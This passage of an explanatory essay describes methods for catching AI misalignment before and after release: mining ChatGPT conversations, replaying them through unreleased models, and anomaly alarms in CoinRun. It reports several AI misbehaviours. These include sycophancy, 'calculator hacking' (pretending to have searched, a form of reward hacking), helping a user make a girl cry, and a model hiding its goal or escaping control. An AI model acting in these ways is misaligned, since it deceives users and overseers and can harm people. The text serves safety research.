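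The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because later training reused answers that contained it. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, and it had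 the same habit.

Users had complained about tone, and nobody counted the word "goblin" until someone suggested it. A program could have compared the frequency of every word before and after the launch. But it would also have found many harmless changes, and even the people who measured the increased use of "goblin" did not at first see it as a serious fault.

In both cases, the training signal appears to have favoured the behaviour. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct. The two OpenAI cases therefore illustrate features that testers failed to anticipate or measure, but they are not clean examples of goal misgeneralization. The spread of goblins beyond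 the Nerdy personality is a closer example, because the Nerdy reward did not apply there.

### Reading how users react

People noticed both of these problems, but they can read only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read the conversations. One model acts as a judge and doesn't need a list of failures to look for. It looks through past conversations from users whose settings allow this and finds ones in which the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, explains what went wrong and quotes the evidence. Models then group the diagnoses into common themes.

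Conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. Because the request was ambiguous, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, though making it once would have been harmless.

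A doubled violation rate helps direct the search, but searching only the group with the higher rate would miss many violations. If a tenth of all conversations showed a worsening mood and had twice the violation rate of the rest, they would contain only about 18% of the conversations with violations.

As a check, Sheahan compared the themes for different models with what was already known about them. The judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched public criticism and OpenAI's reports. This match shows that the judges respond to real differences, but it doesn't measure how many unknown ones they miss.

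Sheahan estimated error rates using a test set of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, with human experts labelling how serious each problem was. GPT-5 did better than two older OpenAI models, o3 and o1, both at judging severity and on F1, a score that combines the share of real failures found with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 alone doesn't show how many failures a judge misses. The test set also contained more bad behaviour than normal traffic does, so false alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in practice. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half the conversations contain a failure, but only about 15% are correct if 1% do.

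This method might miss a sycophantic model that keeps its users happy. A user may end a conversation in a good mood even if the flattery leads to a bad decision weeks later. The method would still catch some sycophancy, because some of GPT-4o's sycophantic answers reinforced negative emotions. Sheahan also describes a user who wanted to make a girl cry and grew more anxious as ChatGPT helped with increasingly harsh tactics.

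### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A user can react to a failure only after meeting it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use conversations with an existing model to find out how its successor will behave. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
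2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using a separate grading model with fixed instructions.
5. If the company releases the model, repeat the measurements on real traffic and compare.

The researchers applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or encouraging self-harm.

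The usual alternative to replay is to test a new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared the two methods on types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Replay's estimates of the rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

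On the planned statistical test for GPT-5.4, though, replay did not predict rates better than assuming that each would stay the same as the previous model's. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers fixed the predictions after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the real results.

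The method's best result as a detector is "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. Williams and colleagues audited replayed conversations and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. Nobody had to guess the behaviour, and it didn't need to be present in the original conversations. But the audit took place after the fact, and the behaviour was relatively common. OpenAI also classes it as reward hacking, so it isn't a clear example of a misgeneralized goal.

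Replay was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT, which OpenAI may be able to fix. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

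### What replay leaves until after release

Replay can reveal a failure before release if the failure appears in a single response to an ordinary conversation and occurs often enough to be in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The audit also has to identify the failure, which is also a problem for automated red-teaming.

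Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release and found no new kind of misalignment. They calculated that any new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000 would almost certainly have appeared in the sample at least ten times. This is reassuring only if the audit can detect everything that appears that often. Calculator hacking is the main evidence so far that it can, and a habit such as mentioning goblins might not count as misalignment.

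Some failures appear only in how people respond. A replay of the Excel conversation could have produced the faulty macro, but no user would have run it and reported that the data was gone. Testers also can't learn from old conversations what people will do with abilities the previous model lacked. In this respect a sample of conversations has the same limits as any other test space, even though nobody designed it.

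Agents that use tools are difficult to test by replay, because an unreleased agent acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A further model then had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulating model lacked these aids. The figure would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

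Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognize as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional evaluations.

### Using public chats instead of private ones

Outside testers usually cannot see a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a set of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of OpenAI's models. They replayed about 100,000 of these through five newer models and compared the results with real rates of misbehaviour.

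The estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rate, and 95% were within a factor of 11. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to its real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. This suggests the behaviour didn't depend on anything new in how people used ChatGPT. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

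Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for the concealed uncertainty category, perhaps because the judge could no longer see when a confident answer had followed hesitant reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, ranking by either measure gave almost the same order. Perhaps ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in Petri's more extreme scenarios. But both scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. If so, neither ranking would help much in finding a particular proxy, since a model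 can do well overall and still be the worst in one situation, as Lim and Neo found with coding agents.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An alarm for unfamiliar situations could in principle work before anything goes wrong, because it responds to the situation instead of the result. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on levels with displaced coins, and whenever the alarm went off, the expert chose the agent's next action. They tested each kind of alarm on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given number of expert actions.

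The first alarms measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. In one version, the agent asked for help if its most likely action had an unusually low probability compared with the training levels. All five versions did better than no help. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

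The researchers next tried Deep-SVDD, a method for detecting anomalies. It trains a network $f$ to place observations from the training levels close to a central point $c$, then scores a new observation $x$ by its distance from that point:

$$s(x)=\lVert f(x)-c\rVert.$$

A high score from the detector triggers a request for help. The detector's input is either the pixels on the screen or the agent's internal activations for each frame. Both versions did better than the uncertainty alarms, clearly with activations and slightly with pixels.

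However, an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the anomaly detectors and much better than the uncertainty alarms. Random requests are spread throughout a level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. The version of Deep-SVDD with internal features also asked throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin, so its advantage may have come from asking early rather than from recognizing what had changed.

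### Why a displaced coin can look familiar

To find out how much better an alarm could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two on the test levels. Both did far better than the earlier methods. One took the pixels as input and triggered a request for help in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal features as input. It triggered requests in 6.1% of time steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Many coins happened to be on ledges, so this was a good strategy for an alarm that could not detect the coin.

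The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. During training, the coin was always next to the end wall, so the agent lost nothing by ignoring it. Let $\phi(x)$ be the agent's internal features for a frame $x$ from the middle of a level, and let $x'$ be the same frame with a coin added. If the network ignores coins, then

$$\phi(x')\approx\phi(x),$$

and any alarm that uses only $\phi$ will give the two frames nearly the same score. The agent met many frames without a coin in the middle of its training levels, so the frame with the coin looks familiar too. The feature that the agent failed to learn about is the one whose movement should have set off the alarm.

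The evidence for this is good but indirect. An alarm trained for high reward might use ledges because they are easy to learn from, even if the features contained a faint trace of the coin. Training a classifier to tell from the features alone whether a coin is on the screen would be a more direct test. Still, the result fits what Langosco and colleagues found with similar agents, whose estimates of future reward did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible.

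An alarm that detects general changes in pixels avoids this problem, but it may hardly respond to the coin, which takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. A tester could build an alarm that tracks the coin's position, but would first have to suspect that the position matters.

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a later research agenda from the same group, reports that in CoinRun and the cheese maze, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did worse than a simple rule that has the agent ask for help after working on a level for a while without solving it. This rule needs no representation of the coin because it relies on training levels normally ending by a certain point. But the agent may already have made its mistake by then. In CoinRun the expert can often send it back for the coin, but many real mistakes can't be undone. The rule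 also wouldn't help when a task appears to finish normally, such as when a flattering answer satisfies the user.

Even a perfect alarm would need someone who knew the intended goal. The CoinRun expert could fill this role because the researchers had trained it on levels with displaced coins. The research agenda gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear surfaces and now finds a vase in its way. Its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase would be bad. A person who hadn't predicted the vase can still answer that immediately if the robot asks first.

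### When the first failure is serious

Learning from real use means that some people encounter the failure before anyone fixes it. The sycophantic GPT-4o was in wide use for only a few days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Waiting for complaints does little harm if the model has a habit such as mentioning goblins, but much more if it reinforces the beliefs of someone in a mental health crisis.

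Replay is most likely to miss the rarest failures, leaving real users to discover them. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. If 500 million users each have one conversation a week, it would happen about 50 times a week. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the bias, much as Uesato and colleagues did for the simulated racing car. But testers would need some idea of which conversations those are.

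A company can limit the harm by releasing a model to a small group first, as OpenAI did with its A/B test and plans to do with volunteers in an "alpha" phase. But a smaller group is less likely to encounter a rare trigger, so the company can also learn less from the release.

For the most serious failures, even a small trial might be too dangerous. *Giving AIs safe motivations* considers systems that could escape human control if they chose to. To check directly that such a system wouldn't escape, its developers would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. If it escaped and people lost control completely, they could not correct the mistake and try again.

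An agent that acts cautiously when unsure would do less damage the first time it fails, and it doesn't always need an expert it can ask for help. According to the research agenda, telling language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, raised their safety scores by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But an agent can quit only if it recognizes that something might be wrong. The CoinRun agent usually ran past the coin without asking for help, and a model that was deliberately hiding its goal would have a reason not to ask.
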